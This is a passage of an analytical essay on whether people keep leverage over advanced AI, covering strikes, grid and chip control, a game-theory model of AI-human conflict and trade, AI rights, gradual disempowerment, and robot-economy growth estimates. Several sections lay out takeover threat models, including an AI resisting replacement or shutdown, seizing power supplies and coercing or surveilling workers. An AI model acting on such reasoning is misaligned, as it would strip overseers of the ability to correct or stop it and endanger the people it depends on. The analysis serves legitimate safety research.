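Withholding labour could work faster, at least where the workers are few and skilled. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle's data-centre campus had six of its eight buildings ready by September, enough to use 618 megawatts. Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs there, but Kern cites a Texas Tribune figure of about 100 people to run the campus. So few people could organise a walkout in an evening, but their employer might also replace them within weeks.

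| What people withhold | Who can withhold it | How soon running systems feel it | The AI's main way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or service | The company running the model, or a government | Minutes to days | A copy running elsewhere |
| Electricity | Grid operators, utilities and regulators | Seconds if they cut supply; never if they only refuse new connections | On-site power, or another region |
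| New chips | A few manufacturers and their governments | Years | Chips already installed or stockpiled |
| Labour | Technicians and workers in power stations, chip plants and transport | Hours to months | Strike-breakers, AI-directed labour or robots |

### When people need the AI too

Withholding support from AI does people more economic harm as they come to rely on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would accept losing 5% of its output for a month to stop an AI that it suspects but can't prove is dangerous. If switching the AI off would reduce output by 2%, the country can credibly threaten to do it. Ten years later, banks, hospitals and freight companies have reorganised around the AI, and switching it off would reduce output by 20%. The country can no longer credibly make that threat, even if the AI needs as many power-station workers as before.

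Some of that cost comes from lost skills. People who spend years supervising reliable automation tend to get worse at doing the job themselves, and when the automation fails, they can perform worse than people did before the job was automated. In a field test in Japan, an AI system controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Such plants keep separate safety systems that can shut them down without AI, but to keep producing chemicals without it, they need operators who remember how to run the plant by hand.

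Hospitals can tolerate less disruption than chemical plants, because patients can't wait for staff to relearn how to sort alarms and test results. An army that used AI to coordinate its air defences would be even more reluctant to switch it off, especially if a rival's air defences kept working. Regular drills without AI could preserve some leverage. If a hospital has recently run for 72 hours without AI, its staff know they can manage, and others have more reason to believe a threat to switch the AI off.

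People's leverage can therefore shrink while AI still needs them. This helps explain how Cotra could be right that AI systems might control the world while still depending on human labour. They could keep people working without having every worker's loyalty, by paying wages, keeping shops stocked, watching for anyone organising a strike and making sure that each person had more to lose by refusing than by going to work.

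Being needed would still give people some bargaining power. After the Black Death killed a third or more of England's people, the surviving labourers won higher wages despite a law against it, but they gained no say in who was king. Workers under an AI might likewise be able to insist on decent treatment without being able to remove the AI from power. The AI would have good reason to replace them as soon as it could.

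### Trading with an AI

Threats may also make an AI more dangerous. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI's main reason to take over would be that people can turn it off.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to analyze a version of this problem. Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can expect this, so it has a reason to resist. People who see it resisting then have more reason to shut it down. Threatening further punishment would do little to deter the AI, because it already expects to be replaced or shut down.

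They give each outcome a value. "Attack" here means trying to destroy the other side or permanently take away its power.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. A treaty would not help, since the side that broke it could destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

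Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for some computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than 5,000, so attacking instead would have left it worse off. They also point to evidence from human conflicts. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today.

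The model is a weaker argument for peace than this suggests. If either side expects an attack, it still does better to attack too and get 1,000 than to keep trading and get nothing. So trade gives each side a reason to keep the peace only if it trusts the other to do the same.

The result also depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of the simple version and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if the first exchange is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/*d*. With *d* at 0.1%, the total never passes 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if *d* is below 0.06%. The numbers are illustrative, and larger deals would allow a higher *d*, but *d* can also stand for the chance that trade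 ends after any given exchange. An AI that expects robots to replace its human suppliers soon would have a high *d*.

Salib and Goldstein accept that peace through trade fails if people have nothing to offer. But they think people may still have something to offer after AI surpasses them at every job, because of *comparative advantage*. It can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a task if your time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, losing $500 in earnings. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant.

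An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time as a human worker is, but it might be short of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It pays people to maintain its servers because using chips to steer repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. This is a good bargain for both sides because people don't need AI chips to live. If the AI is short of energy, however, the bargain no longer works, because people need energy too. The AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and leave people to starve.

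The dispute in Texas is uncomfortably close to the bad case because data centres and households there are competing for electricity and water. But much of the 474 gigawatts may never materialise, and electricity companies can build more power stations.

Comparative advantage also guarantees only that people can sell their work at some price, which may be too low to live on. Suppose repairing a robot would take the AI chip time worth $50, and a technician will do it for $30. The AI hires the technician. If chips become so plentiful that the same time is worth $2, the technician has to accept less than $2 or lose the job. A strike would then have little effect, because the AI could do the repair itself with $2 of chip time. People might keep trading with the AI long after the trade had stopped protecting them.

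Giving AIs rights could also weaken the leverage people have now. *Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. People would give up their quickest way to stop the AI, hoping it would no longer want to fight. A capable AI that could own property might also eventually own most of it.

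*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people can grant AI rights and keep the off-switch by weighing the rights of both sides with due process, as human rights law does. A full hearing would take far longer than OpenAI's 30 minutes. But a law on AI could allow an emergency shutdown with a hearing afterwards, just as police can arrest a person before trial.

### Losing the hold on states and firms

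People also have leverage over the companies and governments that run AI, and they could lose it even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. Pay for work makes up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend.

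Governments need people for taxes, administration and war. Kulveit and colleagues follow historians who think this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights, because states wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and ran the surveillance, a government could manage without most people's cooperation. Unions would lose their leverage earlier, once employers could use AI instead of workers.

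Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money, could shift the problem to citizens' relationship with their government. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If citizens depend on government payments instead, the government has leverage over them.

Binder makes the same argument using the example of oil. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people, and often do. He thinks full automation could turn every state into a petrostate. He also notes that horses worked the fields and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary.

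Norway remained a democracy after finding a great deal of oil, which makes it the standard counterexample. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, staff the hospitals and serve in the army. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but no country has yet shown whether they can survive when the government doesn't need its people.

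Pensioners may be a better counterexample. Most have stopped working and few could fight, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. Unlike horses, people can vote, own shares and write constitutions before they are no longer needed. But votes are only part of what protects pensioners. Younger workers support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI company's owners would have no such reason to support people who had been automated out of work.

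*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several of these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. People who are losing power have a strong motive to interrupt that progress, and voters in Texas have just elected a governor who promised to do so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, so resistance would get harder the longer people waited.

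Workers may find it hardest to organise when organising would work best. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Binder likewise thinks an early robot boom could draw more people into factories. Workers would then have the most leverage partway through the change, when they were scarce, well paid and least inclined to strike over something that hadn't happened yet.

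## Why companies automate this work, and how fast machines could multiply

If chipmakers, power companies and builders each automate the jobs they struggle to fill, AI could stop needing people without anyone planning it.

### What employers would gain

The pressure to automate may be strongest in chip production. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that AI companies were already straining TSMC, and that TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected in a year or two. Anything that helped TSMC open and staff new fabs sooner would be very valuable.

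Lee wasn't sure that workers were the bottleneck. Replacing them would save a chipmaker thousands of salaries, but he asked whether the plant would also make many more chips. He assumed that chipmakers had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines. Cotra answered that she was thinking more about building new fabs than speeding up existing ones. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that a shortage of expertise, rather than labor, was holding them up. If he is right, an AI that could explain what an experienced Taiwanese engineer knows would help companies build fabs before robots did.

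Data centres need electricians, pipefitters and welders, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, expects the United States to run short of them. Its paper *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that by 2030 the country will need between 63,000 and 140,000 skilled workers beyond normal growth, depending on whether the AI boom fades or lasts. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, and teachers are scarce because an electrician with data-centre experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 on site but often only $50,000 to $70,000 teaching.

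According to CSIS, labour is a fairly small part of a data centre's cost, while delay is very expensive. A rough calculation supports this. At CSIS's figure of 1,800 hours of electricians' work per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site needs 90 electricians for a year, which costs about $9 million. At the server costs given in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the first of the technical posts behind his article, the site would cost about $3.5 billion. If investors want a return of 10% a year, each month that the servers sit idle costs them about $29 million, or about three times the electricians' pay for the whole job.

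An owner facing that bill would pay a lot to finish the wiring a month early, and would pay as much for people to do it as for a robot. People can already do the job, whereas a shortage of workers makes automation more attractive only once there is a machine to buy. To increase the supply of workers, CSIS recommends more apprenticeships, better support for instructors and some immigration, and Google has given $10 million to train electricians.

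Governments also want robots for strategic reasons, so they may buy ones that a private company would reject as unprofitable. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to its industrial system and turns AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build artificial general intelligence but still come to dominate industry. If an automated economy doubled every year, as Binder calculates, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival.

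### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder uses a simple calculation to show why investors would rush to buy capable robots. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. If it works all 168 hours of the week, it saves its owner $5,040 a week and pays for itself in about six weeks.

The price is plausible if companies make as many humanoid robots as they do cars, since the two contain similar parts. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, though Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* puts the usual cost today in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

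A robot may not be able to replace a person for all 168 hours of the week. Many workplaces close at night, and a robot may be slow. If it works 40 hours a week at half human speed, it saves only $600 a week. The repair bills and the higher price in this table are invented.

| Price | Hours a week | Speed | Repairs a week | Net saving a week | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 168 | Human | None | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
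| $30,000 | 40 | Half human | None | $600 | 50 weeks |
| $30,000 | 40 | Half human | $200 | $400 | 75 weeks |
| $150,000 | 40 | Half human | $200 | $400 | About 7 years |

Many manufacturers would still buy a machine that paid for itself in 50 or 75 weeks, so automation can make financial sense under much worse assumptions than Binder's. But if all of those assumptions held at once, a robot would take seven years to pay for itself, and few companies would wait that long when the robot might wear out first.

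The robot also needs computing power. Binder estimates that a server, with its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, costs $425,000 and could supply enough computation for about 130 robot workers, or roughly $3,300 per worker. But he uses a middle estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If robots needed a hundred times the middle estimate, the computing for each worker would cost over $300,000, far more than the robot's body.

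### From directed workers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the automation of physical work into three stages. It is a rough research note published through Forethought, and Davidson and Hadshar say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect AI to take over office work first, because there is more data about it and it involves fewer practical difficulties.

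In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that the AI can watch the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar think this could bring ordinary workers close to the level of the best ones, roughly doubling what each produces. Better-run companies could triple output, since the most productive firms are about three times as productive as the average. Output could double again if many office workers moved into manual jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output twelvefold, which they round to tenfold.

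A tenfold increase in output looks too high, at least without a great deal of new equipment. Even with perfect instructions, workers still need materials. Binder's estimates suggest that if American plants ran their existing machinery every hour of the week, they would produce only a little over twice as much as they do now. Many office workers might also refuse to retrain as pipefitters.

For people's leverage, though, who could do the work matters more than the size of the increase. When AI directs human labour, it still needs people's hands but no longer needs their expertise. A chip plant that depends on a few hundred specialists would need only people nearby who could follow instructions and hold a tool steady. Lee thinks a society run this way could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. So even on his long timeline, skilled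 workers could lose their special bargaining power well before AI stopped needing people. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of people to keep such a society going, which would make it hard to replace everyone in a general strike.

Robots take over the manual work in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar call the machines self-replicating because a network of factories, in which some machines make parts for others, can produce more of everything in it. They don't mean that one robot would build another by itself. Humanoid robots might be common at first because most equipment suits human bodies, but later factories could have equipment designed for machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at the start of this stage, compared with six years for the last doubling worldwide.

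The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build products from atoms up. Small things can often copy themselves faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar use these animals to suggest how fast robots might eventually multiply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds the example of duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours.

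*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own. Picking a different organism could easily give a different answer, and fruit flies in a laboratory live on food that somebody else has made. Epoch AI prefers choosing a particular technology and working out what AI would need to build it. The only public example it could think of was Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which abundant robot labour might double within weeks.

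### Where the one-year doubling comes from

The appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* derives the one-year figure in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

The first compares the value of a factory with what it produces. American manufacturing adds about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, it would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years, to double the original stock. If the new factories started work at once and their output was reinvested too, doubling would take less than a year and a half.

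Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. The true doubling time could be longer, because factories take time to build and the calculation leaves out what employers now pay their workers. But automated factories could run at night, and they guess that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly a year or less. Much of the reduction comes from the guess about AI managers, which has the least evidence of these adjustments.

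The second way starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and, under expert AI direction, gets twice as much done per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

But five months is too short for a doubling time, because the $100,000 covers only a share of the cost of the factory that made the robot. If the number of robots kept doubling, manufacturers would soon need new factories, and building those in weeks instead of a year or two would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would also do the office work that now adds to a robot's price. They trust this calculation less than the first.

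The appendix assumes a doubling time of one year in some places. But after comparing robots with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled in about two years, it concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". Whether a doubling takes one year or three makes a large difference to how long AI would depend on human industry. Ten doublings, which multiply a number by about a thousand, would take ten years at one year each and thirty at three.

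Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the robot population has doubled between one and five times. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that would take three months each, and so on, so the number of robots would become infinite in six years. A shortage of energy or some other limit would stop this first. Their most aggressive extrapolation ends with robots doubling in less than a second, which is a good reason not to take the later part of the curve literally.

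### Binder's model of an economy without workers

Binder tries to replace these rough estimates with data on what American industries buy and own. He uses *input-output tables*, which record how much each industry buys from each of the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

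In the simplest model, an economy makes only one thing, which serves as both machinery and raw material. To produce $1 of output a year, it needs $2 of capital, meaning machines and buildings. It uses up 40 cents of that output as inputs. Each year 5% of the capital wears out, and replacing it costs another 10 cents. This leaves 50 cents for new capital. Adding 50 cents to $2 of capital makes the economy grow by 25% a year.

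In general, the growth rate *g* is output minus inputs and wear, all divided by capital. The doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, where ln 2 is about 0.69, so an economy growing at 25% a year doubles in 2.8 years. To double every year with the same inputs and wear, this economy would have to produce each dollar of output with only about 80 cents of capital.

Real industries depend on one another, so a slow one can hold back the rest. Suppose machine makers need $1 of machinery and 20 cents of electricity for each dollar of yearly output, and power companies need $4 of machinery for each dollar of electricity they supply a year. If nothing wears out, each dollar of yearly machine output requires $1.80 of machinery, with $1 in the machine factories and 80 cents in the power stations. Output then grows by 1 ÷ 1.8, or 56% a year compounded continuously, and doubles in 15 months. If power stations cost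 twice as much, doubling takes nearly 22 months, even though the machine factories have not changed.

Binder does the same for hundreds of industries at once. Let *x* be the list of what each industry produces. For an economy that reinvests everything,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *A* holds the inputs each industry uses up, *D* holds the inputs it needs to replace worn-out capital, and *K* holds the capital it requires for each dollar of yearly output. The equation means that output has to cover inputs, replacements and growth. Only one value of *g* lets every industry grow at the same rate with positive output, and that is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. Economists name it after von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

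Binder's detailed calculation uses 398 of the 402 industries in the American tables for 2017. He adds two more, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres, and assumes they replace all human labour. He finds that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

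| Assumption added | Plants keep present hours | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing have a price | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil-fuel costs double | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

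So construction delays alone leave the doubling time well under two years. How much people consume affects it more. Binder's article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, while the last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much a society would choose to save. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder argues that this is partly because extra factories are of little use without extra workers, and that competing companies and countries would reinvest far more once robots could staff the factories.

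In this economy, robots are only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third. A robot could pay for itself in six weeks while the economy took a year to double, because the economy also has to make steel, factory buildings and power stations, which take much longer to earn back their cost. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* calculates how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself. These times limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

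Binder's article also claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his own detailed figures show a larger effect. At present working hours, if robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but each doubling would take nearly a year longer.

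The result seems to hold outside the United States. Binder repeated the calculation for 17 other rich countries with coarser data. He got doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable. He could not find reliable data for China.

Production methods would presumably change once factories no longer had to suit people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder allows for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived buildings, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. When capital doubles every year, the concrete needed to make a warehouse last fifty years is better used elsewhere. Forethought's podcast interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, also covers the case for disposable infrastructure.

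### The first few years

An economy can't grow at these rates until it has the right mix of industries. The American economy now makes plenty of restaurant meals and office software but too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models how long it would take to change the mix while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level.

Machinery and metal production could double within months, because both start small. Electricity production would grow much more slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If half of output went into investment and new capital took six months to come into use, electricity production would double in 4.3 years and then again in another 2.3. The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year.

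Binder also gives a simpler version, in which investors build a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Let *s* be the share of today's output that they put into it each year, and *c* the capital it needs per dollar of yearly output. The new sector becomes as large as today's economy after

ln(1 + *gc*/*s*) / *g* years

With *g* at 0.6 and *c* at 3, investing 13% of output gives 4.5 years, while investing only 0.1% gives 12.5 years. Cutting the investment by more than 99% therefore adds only eight years, because the sector generates most of its own growth. If Binder is right, even a country that almost all others had refused to join could build a self-sufficient industry fairly quickly, provided it could buy the first machines.

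Self-sufficient AI would not need an economy as large as today's. Cotra guessed that AI now depends on tens of millions of workers. In Binder's model, one robot working day and night replaces about four full-time workers, so ten million robots could do the work of 40 million people. Cotra mentioned production of about 10,000 humanoids a year. If that doubled annually, manufacturers would have built ten million in about ten years. That timing is close to her forecast for self-sufficient AI, but the calculation covers only the number of robots and assumes they could do the jobs.

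### Full automation is the assumption

Binder's model starts once artificial general intelligence has arrived and can control machines well enough to replace every worker. At that point, AI lacks only the hardware to become independent. The model therefore helps estimate how quickly companies could build that hardware, but it can't predict when AI and robots will be that good. Binder accepts this, writing that the usual forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, which "may be right".

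Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same criticism more sharply. The poster thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had revealed very little about how likely it was.

Binder expects adequate robots mainly because remote jobs already require much of what a robot's controller would need. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the opposite view. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers easily do some things that people find hard, such as advanced arithmetic, but do poorly at things that people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup. In the paper's numerical example, AI can do all the cognitive work in a small economy after 11.5 years but can do the physical work only after 92 years.

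The 92-year figure depends heavily on assuming that each hour of physical work takes 10²¹ calculations, nearly 300 times Binder's central estimate, and that the supply of computing grows by only about 20% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the figure would fall to 27 years, even with the same number of calculations per hour. The example shows that an AI could do every office job and still need human physical labor for decades, though not that robots are 92 years away. Binder's account makes such a long dependence look unlikely.

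Binder is less worried about slow adoption. He thinks it might delay automation by a few years, which he calls a rounding error beside the uncertainty over when artificial general intelligence will arrive. He argues that companies could take on AI workers much as they take on skilled immigrants, without first building new infrastructure such as a railway. This is more convincing for software than for mining, which requires delivering robots to the site. A few years could also be most of the time people have to use their leverage while AI still depends on them.

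### If one task in twenty still needs a person

If AI can do nearly every job but not all of them, Binder argues, the people it replaces could do the rest. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and five of them do a job that nobody can yet automate. If machines take over the other 95 jobs and all 95 people move into the remaining one, it has 20 times as many workers, and output can grow twentyfold before a shortage of those workers limits it. By then, he thinks, somebody will probably have automated that job too.

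The arithmetic is right if all 95 can do the job. If only a quarter of them can, the economy has about 29 suitable workers and can grow slightly less than sixfold. The new workers would also have to learn quickly enough. Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings. At one doubling a year, that is a little over four years, about as long as CSIS says it takes to train an electrician. AI instructors might shorten the training, but some workers would still have to move their families to where the work is, such as a mine in Chile.

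Lee expects roughly this pattern to last. He thinks robots will take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while companies hire people for the rest and expand the whole operation. Binder's argument and Lee's forecast can be reconciled, because an economy could grow twentyfold without AI becoming self-sufficient. If the five remaining tasks were all essential, the economy would still depend completely on people, and production would fall to zero if everyone who did those tasks died.

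Whether that would help people keep control depends on who the remaining workers were. A hundred people with a rare skill could stop everything. But if the tasks were simple and AI could direct anyone through them, AI might need only a small, obedient workforce. Cotra therefore wants to know whether AI would need a million people or a thousand, since it might be able to recruit or coerce a thousand.

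If the last tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually slow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains why mathematically. An economy's growth can accelerate if reinvesting its output expands all its important inputs, and if doubling those inputs more than doubles output. If reinvestment can't increase one of the inputs, such as human workers, growth may become slower than exponential. Slower growth would limit how large the machine economy became, but it would matter less for whether a much smaller one could survive on its own.

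### Diminishing returns and chips

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth are sensitive to a small change in one assumption. If doubling all the machines exactly doubles output, growth can continue at the same rate, but if output rises by even slightly less, returns diminish and growth eventually slows.

The criticism applies to earlier models, but Binder also assumes that twice the capital gives twice the output. Over a few years, this assumption may make little difference. If output rose with capital to the power 0.95 instead of 1, each machine would produce about 14% less after capital had grown twentyfold. Growth would be slower, but by then AI might already have all the machines it needed to survive.

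Chips could be a more immediate obstacle. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* thought it plausible that the most advanced chips would hold everything else back, because the chip industry is very complex and takes a long time to expand, however much investors spend. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could start expanding chip production early. He admitted he had not investigated this in detail, and that grouping chips with other products in his model might hide the problem.

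Another reader suggested that it might be hard to build many more of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines quickly, but much easier to make more of the older kinds of chips. If so, an AI that could run on older chips could avoid the bottleneck, though it would need more chips and more electricity to do the same work.

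## How many robots are being installed, and what they do

Binder and others have calculated how fast the number of robots could grow if AI could already control them well. The number of ordinary factory robots is growing much more slowly than that. Humanoid robots may be an exception, but counts of them differ so much that their growth rate is uncertain.

### Robots in factories

At the end of 2025, factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots, 9% more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024. These figures come from the *Press Releases* (2026) of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that compiles the standard statistics.

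Under the official definition, which IFR (2026) uses, an *industrial robot* is an automatically controlled manipulator that people can reprogram for different jobs and that moves along at least three axes. Most are mechanical arms bolted to the floor. A car plant with a thousand of these arms still needs people to program them, bring them parts and free them when they jam, so the 5 million robots have not made 5 million people unnecessary.

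The number of robots in use, or *operational stock*, is partly an estimate, because IFR has traditionally assumed that a robot works for 12 years and then leaves service. The stock at the end of 2024 was 4,664,000, according to ZDNet Korea's *산업용 로봇 설치 10년 새 2배↑…"작년엔 中이 전체의 절반* (2025). Growth of 9% therefore means about 420,000 more robots. The other 180,000 or so that factories installed in 2025 offset old ones that dropped out of the count.

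The 11% rise in installations also makes the recent trend look faster than it was. The 2024 total of 542,000 was 2% below the 2022 record, according to ZDNet Korea, and installations have grown by only about 3% a year since that record. Still, installations in 2025 exceeded IFR's forecast of 575,000 by at least 25,000. IFR now expects 655,000 for 2026, according to Pplware's *Quem lidera o mundo da robótica industrial?*.

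Nearly all of the growth in 2025 came from China. Factories there installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). The rest of the world installed roughly 247,000, about the same as in 2024. US installations rose 12% to nearly 38,500, overtaking Japan's, which fell 19%. Germany's fell 8%.

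China is also the best evidence that a large stock of robots can grow quickly. Its stock of industrial robots passed 1 million in 2021 and reached 2,027,000 in 2024 (China Daily, 2025), growing about 26% a year. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed there in 2025, so a foreign embargo on robots would slow installations but probably not stop them.

American car companies installed 13,500 robots in 2025, about a third of the national total, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). Electrical and electronics companies, which include chipmakers, installed about 3,000. Food companies installed about as many after a 30% rise. The industries that buy the most robots are therefore not the ones AI depends on most directly.

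Shipments of robots that work outside factories are growing faster. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, and 117,000 of those were for transport and logistics. A typical transport robot carries pallets across a warehouse. Mines, power stations and data centres would need robots that can move around, unlike fixed arms, but those robots would also have to do much harder jobs than carrying pallets, such as replacing a transformer.

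### Robots per worker

*Robot density* is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The world average for 2025 was 152, or about one robot for every 66 employees. Density is useful for comparing countries in the same year but misleading for comparing different years, as these figures show. Each figure is the one IFR originally published for that year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
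|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

The national figures for 2023 are in The Korea Herald's *S. Korea leads world in industrial robot adoption* (2024), and the world figure is in IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024).

China's reported robot density fell by about two-thirds in 2024 because IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe Asia and Americas* used updated figures from China's statistics bureau, which counted far more manufacturing workers. A density of 166 robots per 10,000 employees and a stock of 2 million robots imply about 122 million employees. The revision probably also explains most of the fall in the world average, and why IFR could call 152 a new peak after publishing 162 two years earlier. On a consistent basis, China's density rose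 by 147% between 2020 and 2025, according to IFR's *Roboterdichte*.

South Korea's fall from 1,220 to 1,066 is harder to explain. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives the new figure but no reason for the fall. If density really fell 13% in one year, the country must have scrapped tens of thousands more robots than it installed, or hired about 14% more factory workers. Neither is likely, since South Korean factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025, close to their usual number.

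A revised count of employees, as in China, is the more likely cause. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1000 employees* (2026) lists separate sources of workforce data for several countries, including the labour ministry for South Korea, so a change in one source could alter that country's density without affecting the others. The figure of 1,220 may also have been an outlier. South Korea's density was 1,012 for 2022, according to IFR's *Global Robotics Race* (2024), and 1,012 again for 2023. A 21% jump the following year does not fit well with a 3% fall in installations that year.

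Even South Korea, which has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, still employs roughly eight or nine factory workers for every robot. If China had the same ratio, it would have about 13 million industrial robots, more than twice as many as the whole world has today.

### How many humanoids there are

A *humanoid robot* has a roughly human form so that it can work in places designed for people. Companies sold about 7,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to IFR's first count of them, reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Factories installed about 85 ordinary industrial robots for each humanoid sold.

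Other counts are much higher. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in 2025 at 13,317 without naming a source. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives figures for China in 2025 and the first half of 2026, each from a different report. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, published its own figure for the same half-year in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026).

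| Period | Humanoids | Who counted what | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
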